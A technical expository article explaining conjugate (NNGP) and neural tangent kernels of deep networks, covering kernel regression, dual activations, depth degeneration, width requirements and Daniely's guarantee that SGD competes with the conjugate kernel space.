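# Neural tangent and conjugate kernels: what they guarantee about training deep networks with SGD, and what they leave out

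## Networks, SGD and kernel methods

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Kernel methods are older learning procedures that compare inputs through a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel. Mathematicians can write down the function that a kernel method returns and bound the number of examples it needs, but nobody can do this for neural networks in general. Since the 1990s, researchers have found that a network architecture with random starting weights determines kernels. They have also found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, performs about as well as a kernel method on a wide enough network, or behaves almost exactly like one. Most of this theory concerns two kernels. The conjugate kernel comes from the last hidden layer of the untrained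 network, and the neural tangent kernel comes from the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights.

### Networks and their training

The simplest networks are fully connected. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define such a network by a chain of steps. It starts from the input vector $x^{(0)} = x$ and computes

$$x^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell-1)} x^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

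and then the output $W^{(L)} x^{(L)} + b^{(L)}$. The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold the weights. Each vector $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(L)}$ is a hidden layer, and each of its coordinates is a neuron. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on every coordinate separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Without a nonlinear $\sigma$ the whole chain would collapse into a single linear map plus a constant.

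The width of a network is the number of neurons in its largest hidden layer. Petersen and Zech define depth as the number of hidden layers, but most work on kernels counts layers of weights, so that a network with one hidden layer has depth two. By the universal approximation theorem, if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, a network with one hidden layer and enough width can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them.

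*SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) analyses training that starts from random weights, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron. With a suitably scaled activation (for the ReLU, a factor of $\sqrt 2$), every hidden neuron's output then has an average square of one, at any width and depth. Random weights also keep neurons in the same layer from being copies of each other. Two neurons that started with identical incoming and outgoing weights would have identical gradients and so would stay identical throughout training.

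A loss function $\ell(\hat y, y)$ measures how bad the prediction $\hat y$ is when the right answer is $y$; the squared loss $(\hat y - y)^2$ is an example. What one wants is a small average loss over the distribution that the examples come from. What one can compute is the average loss on the examples at hand. SGD lowers it in small steps. At step $t$ it takes a batch $S_t$ of examples, often a few dozen or a few hundred, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

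$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{S_t}(w_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient on a random batch equals, on average, the gradient on all the data, and takes a fraction of the computation. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy but each step slower to compute. Theorems often assume a fresh batch at every step, whereas practitioners go through the same training set many times. When the training set is reused, Daniely's guarantees apply to the loss on that set, and extend to new examples only if the set is large enough.

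Networks for images are usually convolutional. A neuron in a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every input number. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch, say three pixels by three, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a filter in the first layer has 27 weights, while a fully connected neuron has 3,072. The outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel, and a layer has many channels. The number of channels corresponds to width in a fully connected network, so an "infinitely wide" convolutional network has infinitely many channels. To turn the final channels into a prediction, older networks fed every position of every channel into fully connected layers. *Network In Network* (Lin et al., 2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces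 each channel with its average over all positions. Pooling has no weights to fit, and it makes the prediction less sensitive to where an object is in the image.

The standard benchmark in this literature is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equally large classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Training uses 50,000 of the images. Accuracy is the share of the other 10,000 that a method labels correctly, and random guessing gives 10%.

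### Kernels, their function spaces and their norms

A kernel is a function of two inputs, $\kappa(x, z)$, that equals an inner product of feature vectors:

$$\kappa(x, z) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(z) \rangle.$$

The map $\phi$ from inputs to feature vectors is called the feature map, and the vectors may have infinitely many coordinates. A function $\kappa$ has a feature map exactly when, for every finite list of inputs, the matrix of values $\kappa(x_i, x_j)$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

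Take inputs with two coordinates and the quadratic kernel $\kappa(x, z) = (x_1 z_1 + x_2 z_2)^2$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\kappa(x,z) = x_1^2 z_1^2 + 2\, x_1 x_2\, z_1 z_2 + x_2^2 z_2^2,$$

which is the inner product of $\phi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\, x_1 x_2,\ x_2^2)$ with $\phi(z)$. Computing the kernel takes one inner product and one squaring, and nobody has to write the features down. With many coordinates and higher powers the saving becomes enormous.

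The functions that are linear in a kernel's features have the form $f_v(x) = \langle v, \phi(x) \rangle$ for some vector $v$. They make up the kernel space, also called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The kernel norm $\|f\|_\kappa$ is the length of the shortest $v$ that produces $f$. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, quote the classical theorem that each kernel has exactly one such space, so the space and the norm do not depend on the choice of feature map. For the quadratic kernel, the space consists of the functions $a x_1^2 + b x_1 x_2 + c x_2^2$, and the norm is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/2 + c^2}$. For example, $x_1 x_2$ has norm $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, and $100\,x_1 x_2$ has norm about 71. The function $x_1$ is not in the space, because every function in the space takes the same value at $x$ and at $-x$.

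A kernel is universal if the functions in its space can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs arbitrarily well. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x - z\|^2 / 2s^2)$ is universal, but the quadratic kernel is not. On unit vectors, the Gaussian kernel is a power series in $\langle x, z\rangle$ in which every power has a positive coefficient, so its space contains polynomials of every degree. Universality does not limit the kernel norm of the approximation, which may grow without bound as the approximation to a complicated function improves.

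### Kernel regression

Suppose $m$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$ are available. Kernel regression looks for the function in the kernel space that minimizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^m \big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)^2 + \lambda \|f\|_\kappa^2 ,$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the price of a large norm. The space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the answer does not need them. Any part of $v$ perpendicular to all the training feature vectors $\phi(x_j)$ changes no training prediction and only adds length, so the best $v$ is a combination of those $m$ vectors. The search reduces to $m$ coefficients, and solving for them gives the prediction formula

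$$f(x) = k(x)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} y .$$

Here $G$ is the $m \times m$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between the new input $x$ and each training input, and $y$ is the vector of labels. In effect, each training example contributes in proportion to its similarity to $x$, after a correction for the similarities among the training examples.

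With the quadratic kernel and two examples, label $1$ at $(1,0)$ and label $-1$ at $(0,1)$, the matrix $G$ is the identity, and the formula with $\lambda = 0$ gives $f(x) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$. If the label $-1$ is at $(-1,0)$ instead, all four entries of $G$ equal one, $G$ has no inverse, and no function in the space fits both labels. *Interpolation with the polynomial kernels* (2022) attributes this to the finite number of features, which allows $G$ to be singular even when all the inputs differ. With a universal kernel, $G$ is invertible whenever the inputs are distinct, and regression with $\lambda = 0$ gives the smallest-norm function that fits the labels, whatever they are.

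Gradient descent with small steps also converges to kernel regression with $\lambda = 0$, provided $v$ starts at zero and follows the gradient of the squared loss on the whole training set, with no penalty. Each step adds multiples of the vectors $\phi(x_j)$ to $v$, so $v$ stays in their span. Petersen and Zech show that the loss has a single minimizer within that span, the solution of smallest norm. Much of the theory of wide networks shows that their training resembles this calculation.

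The formula's practical weakness is the amount of computation it requires. For the CIFAR-10 training set, $G$ has 2.5 billion entries, and each can be slow to compute if the kernel comes from a deep convolutional architecture.

### How many examples SGD needs with a kernel

SGD also works directly on functions in a kernel space, one example at a time, and here there is a clean classical bound. It assumes a normalized kernel, meaning $\kappa(x,x) = 1$ for every input, and a convex loss that is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size $\delta$ in the prediction changes the loss by at most $L\delta$. Then, for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, SGD returns a function whose expected loss on new data is within $\varepsilon$ of the best function of kernel norm at most $M$, after about

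$$\left( \frac{LM}{\varepsilon} \right)^2$$

examples.

The proof is short. Let $v^*$ be the vector behind the best function of norm at most $M$, start from $v_1 = 0$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the $t$-th example. After each step the squared distance to $v^*$ satisfies

$$\|v_{t+1} - v^*\|^2 = \|v_t - v^*\|^2 - 2\eta \langle g_t, v_t - v^* \rangle + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2 .$$

Because the loss is convex in $v$, the inner product in the middle is, on average, at least the current loss minus the loss at $v^*$. The kernel is normalized, so each feature vector has length one and $\|g_t\| \le L$. The starting distance is at most $M$. Summing over $T$ steps bounds the average excess loss by $M^2/(2\eta T) + \eta L^2/2$, and the learning rate $\eta = M/(L\sqrt T)$ makes this bound $LM/\sqrt T$. That is at most $\varepsilon$ once $T$ reaches $(LM/\varepsilon)^2$. By convexity, the loss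 at the average of $v_1, \dots, v_T$ is no greater than the average of their losses, so the same bound applies to it.

The bound depends on the function's kernel norm and not on the number of features, which is why the norm will matter so much when the kernel comes from a network. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, learning $x_1 x_2$ under the quadratic kernel takes about 50 examples, and learning $100x_1x_2$ takes about 500,000. Daniely adds that no algorithm with the same guarantee can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

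A guarantee of this form is competitive, meaning that it compares the learned function with the best function of bounded norm in the kernel space. If that function predicts badly, the function SGD learns may too. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the kernel space contains a good predictor of moderate norm.

### Why networks lack such a guarantee

The proof used convexity at its central step, but a network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. For example, take the network $a \max(bx, 0)$ with one training example, $x = 1$, $y = 1$, and the squared loss. The weights $(a,b) = (2, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 2)$ both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at $(1.25, 1.25)$, the prediction is about 1.56 and the loss about 0.32, whereas a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) explains that the usual losses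 are convex in the network's predictions, but the way those predictions depend on the weights makes the loss non-convex in the weights.

Non-convexity alone does not prevent successful training. Some large networks have loss landscapes without isolated bad valleys. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) report a proof by Nguyen that all global minima of sufficiently oversized networks with piecewise-linear activations belong to one connected region. They also caution that the older argument for the rarity of bad minima, an analogy with disordered magnets, rests on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical architectures. Even when the good solutions are connected, this does not prove that SGD reaches them in reasonable time.

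Computational complexity sets a stricter limit on what can be proved about SGD. Daniely thinks there is probably no theorem showing that SGD competes with every function the network can represent, even under mild limits on the weights. Daniely and colleagues cite results that make predicting even slightly better than chance computationally hard, already for depth-two networks with very few hidden neurons, under the unproved assumption that certain other problems have no efficient solution. These results apply to every efficient algorithm, including SGD, but they concern the worst case, which real data such as photographs need not resemble. A theorem that covers all data has to cover the worst case too, so any guarantee must either restrict the data or guarantee less than the performance of the best network.

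One weaker guarantee is that SGD does nearly as well as the best function in a kernel space. Freezing every layer except the last makes the output linear in the remaining weights and the loss convex, and the frozen layers act as a feature map.

### From random networks to kernels

In 1996, in work on Bayesian neural networks, Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. In that limit, its outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances given by a fixed kernel. In 2009, Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul derived such kernels in closed form for ReLU and related activations, composed them to imitate several layers, and used them in kernel classifiers.

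These results described networks before training or replaced them with kernels. In work first released in 2016, Daniely and colleagues defined a kernel for a broad family of architectures, including convolutional ones. They proved that one can approximate any function of bounded norm in the kernel's space by adjusting only the last layer of a large enough random network. Daniely extended this result to SGD on all layers at once in 2017. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues showed that, as width goes to infinity, a network trained by gradient descent follows the gradient of a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which stays constant during training. A constant kernel also means that the network's internal representation of its inputs hardly changes. Huang and Deng describe how theorists have since shifted their attention to networks whose representations do change.

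## The conjugate kernel of an architecture

The conjugate kernel compares two inputs by taking the inner product of their last hidden layers in the same untrained network. In a narrow network the result depends on the random weights, but as the width grows it converges to a number that depends only on the two inputs and the architecture. Daniely and colleagues showed how to compute that number for a broad family of architectures from a diagram they call a computation skeleton.

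### From a skeleton to a network

A computation skeleton is a directed graph without cycles. Its input nodes stand for the parts of the input, every other node carries an activation function, and one node is the output. An edge from $u$ to $v$ means that $v$ takes the result of $u$ as an input. The skeleton has no weights or width. To turn it into a network, we choose a number $r$, replace every non-input node with $r$ neurons that share its activation, connect all the neurons at one end of each edge to all the neurons at the other, and add a layer of linear output neurons on top.

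A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons thus has $r = 500$ and a skeleton that is a chain of three nodes above the inputs. In a convolutional network, the skeleton has one node per position in each layer, and each node has incoming edges only from its own patch. The $r$ copies are the channels. Daniely and colleagues give each position its own weights to keep the notation simple, and they call the extension to shared filters straightforward.

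Each input is a list of $n$ unit vectors. A coordinate equal to $+1$ or $-1$ is already a unit vector in one dimension. A pixel with brightness $p$ between $-1$ and $1$ becomes the point $(\sin\frac{\pi p}{2}, \cos\frac{\pi p}{2})$ on a circle, and a category becomes a one-hot vector. With this convention, every input has kernel value 1 with itself.

### The dual activation and the recursion

Take a fully connected network and two inputs, $x$ and $z$, scaled to length one. A neuron in the first hidden layer has random normal weights $w$, so the sums $X = \langle w, x\rangle$ and $Y = \langle w, z\rangle$ are jointly normal. Each has mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is $\rho = \langle x, z\rangle$. The neuron outputs $\sigma(X)$ for one input and $\sigma(Y)$ for the other. The product of these outputs varies from neuron to neuron, but its average over $r$ neurons approaches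 the expected value

$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(X)\,\sigma(Y)\big].$$

Daniely and colleagues call this function the dual activation of $\sigma$. Because they scale $\sigma$ to an average square of one, $\hat\sigma(1) = 1$.

The second layer repeats the first. Its weights are independent of everything below, so its sums are again jointly normal once the first layer's outputs are known. Their correlation is the average product in the first layer, which is close to $\hat\sigma(\rho)$. The second layer therefore has kernel value $\hat\sigma(\hat\sigma(\rho))$. When a node has several incoming nodes, each contributes an equal share of the variance, and the correlation is the average of their kernel values. For the whole skeleton this gives

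$$\kappa_v(x,z) = \hat\sigma_v\!\left(\frac{1}{|\mathrm{in}(v)|}\sum_{u \in \mathrm{in}(v)} \kappa_u(x,z)\right),$$

where $\mathrm{in}(v)$ is the set of nodes with an edge into $v$. An input node starts the recursion with the inner product of its own part of $x$ and $z$. The value at the output node is the conjugate kernel. If the neurons also have random constant terms, known as biases, that supply a share $\beta$ of the variance, the average $a$ inside the brackets becomes $(1-\beta)a + \beta$.

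This kernel has several names. Daniely and colleagues call it the compositional kernel of a skeleton and define it using dual activations. Daniely's later paper on SGD calls the same objects the conjugate kernel and conjugate activations. Researchers who come to it from Bayesian statistics call it the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. *Correspondence of NNGP Kernel and the Matérn Kernel* (Muyskens and Priest, 2024) treats NNGP and conjugate as synonyms, and describes the kernel as representing infinitely wide networks in which only the last layer trains.

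The Gaussian process view keeps the last layer's weights random as well. The output is then a sum of many small random terms, and by the central limit theorem it is nearly normal. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, write the recursion in this language as

$$\kappa^{l}(x,z) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(y^{l-1}(x))\,\sigma(y^{l-1}(z))\big].$$

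Here $y^{l-1}$ is the random sum that enters a neuron one layer below, $\sigma_w^2$ is the weight variance multiplied by the number of inputs to a neuron, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases. Two 2018 papers, by Lee and colleagues and by Matthews and colleagues, are credited with extending Neal's result to several layers. According to the review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), the limit also holds for convolutional and attention networks. If we take this Gaussian process as a prior and observe labels with noise of variance $\lambda$, the best guess for a new input is given by the kernel regression formula from the previous section. This guess is the average output of a network with a random last layer, conditioned on the data, whereas Daniely and colleagues study which functions a well-chosen last layer can produce. Both use the same kernel, up to the constants $\sigma_w^2$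 and $\sigma_b^2$.

### Hermite polynomials turn the expectation into a power series

Hermite polynomials reduce the two-dimensional integral that defines $\hat\sigma$ to a sum. The first three normalized Hermite polynomials are $h_0(x) = 1$, $h_1(x) = x$ and $h_2(x) = (x^2-1)/\sqrt2$. Normalized Hermite polynomials are orthonormal under the standard normal distribution, meaning that $\mathbb{E}\,h_m(X)h_n(X)$ is one if $m = n$ and zero otherwise. Any activation with finite $\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(X)^2$ expands as $\sigma = \sum_i a_i h_i$, where $a_i = \mathbb{E}\,\sigma(X)h_i(X)$.

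What remains is to handle two correlated variables. Liang and Tran-Bach (2020), in *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks*, do so with a classical identity. By Mehler's formula, the joint density of $X$ and $Y$ is the product of their separate densities times $\sum_k \rho^k h_k(x) h_k(y)$. Multiply this by $h_m(x)h_n(y)$ and integrate. Orthogonality removes every term except the one with $k = m = n$, so the result is $\rho^n$ if $m = n$ and zero otherwise. Inserting the expansion of $\sigma$ gives

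$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \sum_{i \ge 0} a_i^2\, \rho^i .$$

The coefficients are squares, so none is negative, and for a normalized activation they sum to one. The identity activation gives the linear kernel $\rho$. The activation $h_2$ gives $\rho^2$, the quadratic kernel of the previous section, and a suitably scaled exponential gives the Gaussian kernel on unit vectors.

Conversely, any power series with non-negative coefficients $b_i$ that sum to one is the dual of the activation with $a_i = \sqrt{b_i}$. Composing two such series gives another, so a stack of fully connected layers has the same conjugate kernel as a single layer with some other activation. Daniely and colleagues suggest using this to reduce the number of layers.

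### The kernel of a ReLU network

For the normalized ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \sqrt2\max(z,0)$, the sum has a closed form. The quickest route uses another fact from the same paper, that the derivative of $\hat\sigma$ is the dual of the derivative of $\sigma$. The derivative of the ReLU is a step, equal to $\sqrt2$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise, and the dual of the step is twice the probability that $X$ and $Y$ are both positive. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta = \arccos\rho$ both have a positive inner product with a random direction with probability $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, so the dual of the step is $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$. At $\rho = -1$ the two sums are never both positive and $\hat\sigma$ is zero. Integrating from there gives

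$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}.$$

This is Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernel. With the coefficients rounded to three decimals, its series begins

$$0.318 + 0.5\,\rho + 0.159\,\rho^2 + 0.013\,\rho^4 + \dots$$

The constant, linear and quadratic terms hold 97.7% of the total weight, and there are no odd powers above the first. A single ReLU layer without biases therefore cannot represent a product of three different coordinates. Adding a second layer or a bias gives the kernel every power and makes it universal on unit vectors.

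Suppose two inputs have correlation 0.5. Then $\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \approx 0.866$ and $\arccos\rho = \pi/3$, and the kernel value after one ReLU layer is

$$\frac{0.866 + \tfrac{2\pi}{3}\cdot 0.5}{\pi} \approx 0.609 .$$

Putting 0.609 back into the formula gives $(0.793 + 2.226\cdot 0.609)/\pi \approx 0.684$ after two layers. The inputs look more alike to the deeper network than to the shallow one, and the same happens to every pair:

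| Correlation of the inputs | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

After ten layers, even two exactly opposite inputs have a kernel value of about 0.85.

### Why very deep fully connected kernels degenerate

The increase $\hat\sigma(\rho) - \rho$ equals $(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - \rho\arccos\rho)/\pi$, which is positive for every $\rho$ below one and zero at one. Each further layer therefore raises the kernel value, and since the value can never exceed one, it converges. The limit must be a fixed point of $\hat\sigma$, and the only fixed point is one. Daniely and colleagues prove more generally that, for every activation except the identity and its negative, the kernel value tends to the same constant for all pairs of inputs that are neither identical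 nor opposite as layers are added.

The constant depends on the slope of $\hat\sigma$ at one, $\mu = \sum_k k\,a_k^2$. Liang and Tran-Bach explain this dependence with a model of family trees. The family starts from one ancestor, each individual has $k$ children with probability $a_k^2$, and $Z_L$ is the size of generation $L$. The kernel value after $L$ layers is the expected value of $\rho^{Z_L}$. For a correlation $\rho$ strictly between zero and one, $\rho^{Z_L}$ equals one if the family has died out and shrinks towards zero if the family keeps growing, so the limit is the probability of extinction. If $\mu \le 1$, the family dies out for certain and the kernel tends to one. If $\mu > 1$, the family survives with positive probability and the kernel tends to a constant below one. An activation whose average output is zero has $a_0 = 0$, so every individual has at least one child, the family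 never dies out, and the kernel of any two distinct inputs tends to zero.

Either limit is useless for regression. If all kernel values are one, the training set's matrix $G$ is all ones, and regression can only predict a constant. If the kernel is zero for every pair of distinct inputs, $G$ is the identity, so regression fits the training labels perfectly but predicts zero for every new input.

The ReLU has $\mu = 1$, the borderline case, so its kernel degenerates slowly. Hayou and colleagues proved that the gap between the kernel value and one shrinks like $9\pi^2/(2l^2)$, or about $44/l^2$, after $l$ layers for networks initialized on the edge of chaos. This is the set of weight and bias variances at which a small difference between two inputs neither grows nor shrinks with depth. In the ordered phase, on one side of this boundary, the gap shrinks exponentially, and in the chaotic phase,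 on the other side, nearly identical inputs drift apart. The edge of chaos is a curve for smooth activations such as tanh, but for the ReLU it is a single point, with no bias and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which is equivalent to the factor of $\sqrt2$ in the normalized activation.

Degeneration matters less in practice for architectures that are not long chains of fully connected layers. Daniely and colleagues remark that most deep architectures they know of have at most five fully connected layers in a row. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, also degenerate more slowly. In the version that Liang and Tran-Bach analyse, a layer maps $\rho$ to $(1-s)\,\hat\sigma(\rho) + s\rho$, where $s$ is the share of the variance that bypasses the activation, so each layer changes $\rho$ by less.

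SGD can still train a network whose kernel is degenerate. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau proved in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the tangent kernel also degenerates with depth, and they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. At depth 300, networks initialized on the edge of chaos learned to classify the digits with SGD. Training the linearized network, which amounts to using the tangent kernel, gave about 10% accuracy, no better than random guessing. Kernels computed at the start of training are therefore a poor guide to networks of that depth.

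### Fully connected and convolutional skeletons

The skeleton determines a function's kernel norm, and therefore how many examples it takes to learn that function. Daniely and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two skeletons with ReLU activations, on inputs made of $n$ coordinates that are each $+1$ or $-1$. They allow functions of norm up to $n^{1.001}$.

One skeleton has a single fully connected layer, so its kernel is $\hat\sigma(\langle x,z\rangle/n)$. Because $x_i^2 = 1$, the power series reduces to a weighted sum over sets of coordinates, where each term multiplies the product of those coordinates of $x$ by the product of the same coordinates of $z$. The kernel is symmetric in the coordinates, so all sets of size $k$ have the same coefficient $c_k$, and a product of $k$ coordinates has norm $1/\sqrt{c_k}$. When $z = x$, every term equals its coefficient and the kernel equals one,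 so the coefficients sum to one. There are $\binom nk$ sets of size $k$, so $c_k \le 1/\binom nk$ and the norm is at least $\sqrt{\binom nk}$, which grows like $n^{k/2}$. For two coordinates this bound is of order $n$, which is within the allowance once $n$ is large. For three it is of order $n^{1.5}$, which exceeds the allowance for any activation.

The other skeleton starts with a convolutional layer whose nodes each take $q = (\log n)^{0.999}$ adjacent coordinates, and puts a fully connected layer on top. The same counting applies within a patch, with $q$ in place of $n$. A $\pm1$-valued function of one patch that stays the same when all its inputs change sign has norm at most about $e^{q/2}$ within its patch, ignoring powers of $q$. (Functions without this symmetry may need the odd powers that the ReLU series lacks.) Since $q$ grows more slowly than $\log n$, this norm grows more slowly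 than any power of $n$. The top layer averages about $n$ patches, which multiplies the norm by about $\sqrt n$ for a function of one patch and by about $n$ for a sum of $n$ such functions. Both fit within the allowance of $n^{1.001}$. The convolutional space therefore contains every $\pm1$-valued function of $q$ adjacent coordinates that has this symmetry, and sums of $n$ such functions.

With $n = 1{,}000$, the product of four adjacent coordinates has norm at least 203,000 under the fully connected kernel and at most about 1,270 with a convolutional layer of patches of width four. The classical bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the norm, so it is more than 25,000 times larger for the fully connected skeleton.

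Daniely and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why convolutional networks do better than fully connected ones on images and sound, where nearby values are related. A fully connected network can represent the same local functions by setting most of its weights to zero, but their norm under its conjugate kernel is so large that the kernel guarantee is useless. The argument shows that the convolutional architecture favours local functions even before training, but not that the functions needed for photographs have moderate norm, which has to be tested by experiments on images.

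### How wide the network has to be

All of this concerns the limit of infinite width. Daniely and colleagues also bound how wide a network has to be for its last hidden layer to reproduce the kernel. Let $\delta$ be the allowed probability of failure and $|\mathcal S|$ the number of non-input nodes in the skeleton. For ReLU networks and any error $\varepsilon$ below roughly one over the depth, a width of

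$$r \gtrsim \frac{\text{depth}^2 \,\log(|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

suffices, where $\gtrsim$ hides a constant factor. For any given pair of inputs, the inner product of their last hidden layers, divided by $r$, is then within $\varepsilon$ of the conjugate kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$. For smooth activations that are bounded by a constant $C$, as are their derivatives, the required width is

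$$r \ge \frac{(4C^4)^{\text{depth}+1} \log(8|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which grows exponentially with depth.

The difference comes from how errors accumulate in the proof, which works upwards through the skeleton. At each node, averaging over $r$ neurons introduces a random error of order $1/\sqrt r$, and the node also inherits the error from the nodes below, multiplied by the steepness of the dual activation. For the ReLU this multiplier is about one, so the errors add up, and each layer has to keep its own error below about $\varepsilon/\text{depth}$. For the bounded activations, the proof only shows that the multiplier is at most $2C^2$ per layer, so the errors can compound. Daniely and colleagues conjecture that many other activations behave as well as the ReLU.

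The infinite-width kernel describes a random network well only when the network is much wider than it is deep. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, tracked the distance between two nearby inputs through random tanh networks. Infinite-width theory predicts that this distance stays constant on the edge of chaos. At width $N$, its logarithm instead follows a random walk with a downward drift proportional to $1/N$ per layer. With 64 neurons per layer and a bias variance of 0.05, the squared distance in a typical network falls to about 8% of its starting value over 96 layers.

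Matching the kernel on pairs of inputs does not yet say which functions the network can compute. For that, the 2016 results include a theorem about tuning the last layer alone. Take a loss that is $L$-Lipschitz, a norm bound $M$, and a ReLU network of width

$$r \gtrsim \frac{L^4 M^4\, \text{depth}^2 \,\log(N|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $N$ is now the number of distinct examples that can occur, and $\varepsilon$ is again at most about one over the depth. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random weights, every function of kernel norm at most $M$ has a counterpart that the network can compute by setting its last layer to weights of norm at most $\sqrt2 M$ (measured on features divided by $\sqrt r$). The expected loss of the counterpart is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. The converse also holds, since for every such last layer of norm at most $M$ there is a function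 in the kernel space, of norm at most $\sqrt2 M$, that does as well to within $\varepsilon$. Random features from a wide network are thus no richer than the kernel space, up to these tolerances. Daniely later removed the dependence on $N$.

*Random Features for Compositional Kernels* (Daniely, Frostig and colleagues, 2017) uses a more direct argument for random features in general, which applies to a network with one hidden layer and a bounded activation. A function of kernel norm $M$ is an average over random neurons, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}_w[g(w)\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)]$, for some weighting $g$ whose average square is $M^2$. Averaging over $r$ sampled neurons instead gives an estimate that is correct on average, with variance at most $C^2M^2/r$ if the activation is bounded by $C$. An error of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $(CM/\varepsilon)^2$ neurons, the same order as the number of examples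 that SGD needs with the kernel. For $L = C = 1$, $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 neurons. The general theorem, which also covers deep networks whose last-layer neurons share the same random layers below, requires at least 100 million, before the depth and logarithm factors. Whether the theorem's fourth powers are necessary was an open question in the paper.

Both results prove that good weights exist for the last layer. If the other layers stay frozen, the classical analysis shows that SGD finds them. Ordinary training updates every layer at once, so the features change while the last layer is still adapting to them, and weights that were good for the initial features may not be good for the later ones.

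## What SGD is guaranteed to learn

In 2017, Daniely proved that SGD on all layers at once still competes with the conjugate kernel space if the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough. The lower layers then change so little that a last layer suited to the initial features stays suitable throughout training. Daniely described this as the first polynomial-time guarantee for the standard training algorithm on networks of depth greater than two. Polynomial time means that the network's size and the number of steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size, the norm bound and $1/\varepsilon$. A 2014 result by Andoni and colleagues covered only networks of depth two, trained by full gradient descent to fit low-degree polynomials on Gaussian or uniform inputs.

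### The theorem for ReLU networks

Take a computation skeleton with ReLU activations and conjugate kernel $\kappa$, and a network with $r$ neurons per node. The loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. (A loss with a larger constant $L$ qualifies after division by $L$, with the learning rate multiplied by $L$.) The last layer starts at zero and all other weights start at random. The architecture enters through a single number,

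$$A = 32^{h} \prod_{i=1}^{h} (\deg_i + 1),$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden layers and $\deg_i$ is the largest number of edges entering any node in layer $i$. For a norm bound $M$, an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the conditions are

$$\eta = \frac{\eta'}{r} \ \text{ with } \ \eta' \lesssim \frac{\varepsilon}{A}, \qquad T \gtrsim \frac{M^2}{\eta'\varepsilon}, \qquad r \gtrsim \frac{(T\eta')^2 M^2 A^2 \log\!\big(|\mathcal S|/(\varepsilon\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2} + d .$$

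Here $T$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the dimension of the unit vectors that make up the input. The batch size can be anything. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights, there is a step $t \le T$ at which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(w_t) \;\le\; \min_{\|f\|_\kappa \le M} \mathcal{L}(f) + \varepsilon .$$

The probability $1-\delta$ is only over the draw of the initial weights. Since $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, making a bad draw much less likely requires little extra width. The expectation averages over the random training examples, so a single run can do worse. The theorem's conditions don't involve the distribution of the data, so it holds for noisy labels and for inputs of any kind.

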